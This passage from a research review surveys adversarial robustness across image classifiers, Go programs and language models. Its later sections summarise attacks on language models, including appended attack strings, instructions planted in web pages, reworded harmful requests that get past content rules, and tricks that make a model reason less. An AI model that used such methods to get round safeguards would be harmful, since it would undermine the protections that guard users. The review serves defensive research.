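In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench, with 73.71%. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a modified version of this network, with an extra operation that suppresses small variations in its features. That operation interferes with the gradients AutoAttack relies on. When evaluators replaced it with a smoother approximation while computing gradients, the score fell to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% would be a new record, but the leaderboard did not include it.

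CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures sorted into 100 classes, and scores on it are much lower. The best result on RobustBench was 42.66%, from Wang, Pang and colleagues in 2023, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. The top results on both CIFAR leaderboards have changed little since 2024, so the rapid gains from generated pictures seem to have slowed.

### Web-scale adversarial training and vision-language encoders

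On ImageNet, large collections of real pictures have improved robustness more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures from the web. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Although they trained it only against L-infinity attacks, it also beat earlier L-infinity-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks.

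To keep the computation manageable, they trained in two stages. The long first stage used images shrunk to a quarter of their area and a single attack step, and the short second stage used full-size images and three steps. In a test on ImageNet alone, shrinking the images cut the computation by three-quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD attack only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

Pictures from the web come with captions rather than class labels, so the researchers used the text encoder from a CLIP-style model, which turns a caption into a list of numbers. They left it unchanged and trained the image encoder so that the numbers for an attacked picture would match those for its own caption better than those for other captions in the batch. The model classifies a picture by comparing its numbers with those for the class names.

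The result is therefore also a robust vision-language encoder, but most earlier ones were made with much less compute. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of a finished CLIP model so that its output for an attacked picture stayed close to the original model's output for the clean one. This needs no labels, and the new encoder can replace the old one in larger systems that answer questions about pictures. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues instead ran adversarial training on web data from the start, and reported much higher robustness than such fine-tuning had achieved. That fits the results on ImageNet, where robustness improved when researchers scaled up the adversarial part of the training.

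Starting from a strong ordinary encoder is still useful. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained networks from DINOv3, a large self-supervised model, on ImageNet. One network reached 49.40% robust accuracy with real images alone, 54.34% with 4 million generated images added, and 56.42% when it also learned to match a diffusion model's activations. Not all progress depends on scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes in architecture, especially in the layers that first process the image, made a significant difference to robustness.

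### Scaling ordinary training

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after they are changed. On average, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size.

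These two effects can't be added together, because the larger models generally had more training data (correlation 0.59). When the researchers fitted both at once, the effect of model size hardly changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data fell to 0.46. Going from the smallest training set to the largest would then lower the success rate by about 2 points, compared with 13 in the separate fit. The models also differed in design, training method and data quality. DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, slightly below the rates for models trained on about 155 times as much data.

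The changes that Zimmerli and colleagues call attacks are also very different from PGD. The researchers changed colours at random, laid geometric patterns over the pictures, altered objects in them, and used standard sets of corruptions and drawings. They did not limit the size of the changes or search for the ones that would most harm a particular model. In this report's terms, the study measures robustness to distribution shift. It supports the claim that larger models are more robust to visible disturbances, but gives only weak evidence that more data helps by itself. It does not measure robust accuracy within a small perturbation budget, and the researchers leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

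The trend may not carry over, since the network trained on Instagram pictures improved far more on drawings than under small PGD attacks.

Zimmerli and colleagues also found that training against one kind of disturbance has narrow benefits. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The networks then coped with new shapes of pattern, but not with new colours. Six people labelled pictures covered with the most harmful pattern, and were right more than 93% of the time even when the pattern was at its strongest. The best models were right on about 87% of such pictures.

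### Defences without adversarial training

A cleverer design might produce robust accuracy even if ordinary training at scale doesn't. The best-known recent attempt is *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The network receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. This is meant to force an attacker to fool all the resolutions and layers at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy close to that of the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, without any adversarial training. Perturbations against their model also looked like the target class to people, which is usually a sign of real robustness.

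In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated the defence and found that its random noise and its way of combining predictions hid the useful gradients from standard attacks. Attacks adapted to the defence removed most of the reported robustness.

Diffusion models have raised similar hopes because they learn to remove noise. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of an unmodified diffusion model. With the randomness turned off, it was more robust than an ordinary network to very small perturbations, but much less robust than an adversarially trained network to larger ones. They also retested a 2025 defence that uses such activations and adds random noise to every image it classifies. Its robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws.

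The RobustBench leaderboard also shows why Croce and colleagues encourage tailored attacks. One network with a component based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once evaluators added attacks made on the adversarially trained network it was built from.

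## Evidence from Go programs and language models

The pixel budget is meant to keep a picture's correct label unchanged. Go positions and emails have no equivalent, because one extra stone can decide a game and one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore need another way to establish that a system has made a mistake, and in Go they can check whether the program loses.

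The best Go programs play far better than any person, so weak average performance can't explain their failures. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

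Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with early, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved to later versions and gave KataGo more search as the adversary improved.

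The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at ten million visits.

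This second adversary loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't win by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

### What KataGo may have learned about liberties

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

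David Wu, who developed KataGo, suggested an explanation in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but if the group forms a ring, the total can return to where it started, and the network then counts the same liberties again.

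Suppose a ring of stones has five liberties, an enemy group next to it has seven, and each side can survive only by capturing the other. The ring will normally lose the race. If the network counted around the ring twice, it would get ten liberties and predict that the ring would win.

Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play gives the network little reason to learn a more complicated count. He was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and scarce data was the main cause. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. The activations differed most in a few channels of one layer, and later training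 on ring positions changed the same channels. These results suggest where the network responds to rings, but they don't suggest that it miscounts liberties there.

If Wu is right, the count is a shortcut, because it predicts captures in nearly all training games but fails in a setting that matters. It is not much like the faint patterns in images, because a ring can stretch visibly across the board.

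The weakness extends to other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and would be expected to win almost no games against programs this strong.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case, partly because it has no built-in conflict between average and worst-case performance, unlike the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. For each defence, they measured how often earlier adversaries won, then trained new ones against the defended program:

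| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a new ring-based adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to KataGo's training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 2.5% | 78% |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on this version that uses no ring. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops it from making the recapture it needs. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

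In the second defence, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat the current program and the program to resist that adversary. The final program was harder to beat than the original, but another adversary trained with less than 5% of the program's compute won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many the program could train on. Attacks on images take much less computation to find.

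The third defence, a transformer-based program, tests part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can compare distant points on the board directly, so it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits but had the same weakness, so convolution is not necessary for the failure. The scarcity of rings in self-play could still be responsible, because a transformer may also learn more easily to count without tracking which stones it has already counted.

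A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since done better on a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it on human games in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, then tested it on 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' adversary. By their measure, the attack's probability of success was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. But this test used an old attack, and all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against old attacks.

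The ring failure looks mostly like a gap in training coverage, but training on extra ring positions has fixed it for only some kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues found that a defence learned on one variant often fails on the next, even though the differences between variants hardly matter to a human player. To test the coverage explanation, one could train a program on many kinds of ring, leave some out, and then train new adversaries against it. If the omitted kinds no longer beat the program, coverage was the problem. If the program needed examples of each kind, it would still lack a general method of counting liberties, and more data of the same sort would help only slowly.

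Wu himself told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Model size and adversarial training in text classification

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how a language model's size affects its robustness. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They tested Pythia on six classification tasks: recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, judging how helpful chatbot replies are, judging how harmless they are, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They tested Qwen2.5 on the first four tasks and on whether it refuses harmful requests.

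The attacks added a short string to the end of the text, and the researchers counted how often this changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They designed two of the tasks so that the string could not change the correct label, and checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one with 124 million parameters, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests, but these models had also been given safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much compute an attacker needs, also reports that size alone doesn't consistently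 help in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, but they needed more computation in total because they use more to process each example.

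Howe and colleagues then compared the compute used for adversarial training on the spam task with the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples. For every model size, doubling the adversarial training compute increased the compute the attacker needed, but by less than a factor of two. The attacker therefore gains if both sides double their compute. This advantage was smaller for larger models. Extrapolating this trend suggests that a large enough model would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The attacker's advantage was greater when the attack differed from the one used in training.

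The models had been trained on texts with attack strings only at the end. With the string nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. With the string at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. This looks like a gap in the positions covered by training. Training with strings in many positions and testing on a position left out could confirm it.

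It doesn't explain why the strings work. They might exploit fragile predictive features, and a version of the fixed-target experiment could test that. Researchers would attack ordinary emails so that a classifier labels them spam, attack spam so that it passes as ordinary email, and train a new classifier on the attacked emails with those wrong labels. If the new classifier recognised unaltered spam, the strings must have carried information about what spam looks like.

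### Longer reasoning before an answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users or developers can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing more steps makes two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it give a different answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

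In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, provided the attacker's resources stayed fixed. The researchers had not trained the models against the attacks, and longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary tasks. They saw a similar improvement on images with perturbations of 16/255. But other researchers had made those perturbations for a different chatbot, so the result is evidence about transferred attacks and provides little evidence about attacks optimised against o1 itself.

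Longer reasoning did not always help:

- Harmful requests gave mixed results. More reasoning helped against a fixed collection of known attacks, but an automated attacker that could reword its requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.
- Some unusually long reasoning was unproductive. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones.
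- An attacker could sometimes get the model to reason less, which made it easier to mislead. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three settings in between.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 open models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests.

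The effect reversed when they also counted failures in the reasoning itself, which matters if an attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With p = 0.0001, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one model, robustness to planted instructions measured this way fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret leaks as soon as it appears in readable reasoning, but a planted instruction that the model mentions in its reasoning but does not follow may do no harm.

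Planted instructions look more like a distribution shift than a fragile feature. The models had an explicit rule to ignore such text and often followed it when given more time, so the difficulty was in applying a known rule to unusual input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, less robust models began to benefit from extra reasoning when a smaller attack budget kept the inputs closer to their training data. If this holds generally, longer reasoning adds to good training coverage but can't replace it.

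### Requests without an agreed label

Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of the attackers' success with harmful requests to ambiguity. An attacker can reword a request until a harmless reading is plausible, and human judges then often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where attacks within the usual limit on the size of the change sometimes altered what people saw. A tighter limit reduces the problem for images, but text requires a more precise rule, because neither more training data nor longer reasoning can supply a correct label that people haven't agreed on. Researchers could separate ambiguity from real failures by having several judges label each request and counting only the requests on which they agree.

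Refusals also complicate the measurement of robustness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for the newer Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for its update, Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 also answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered only 56.1%, and a model that answers more often has more chances to fail. The study concludes that answering more often explains most of the increase under one kind of attack, but not under another that relies on persuasion. Image classifiers have to label every picture, so they can't improve their robust accuracy by refusing.
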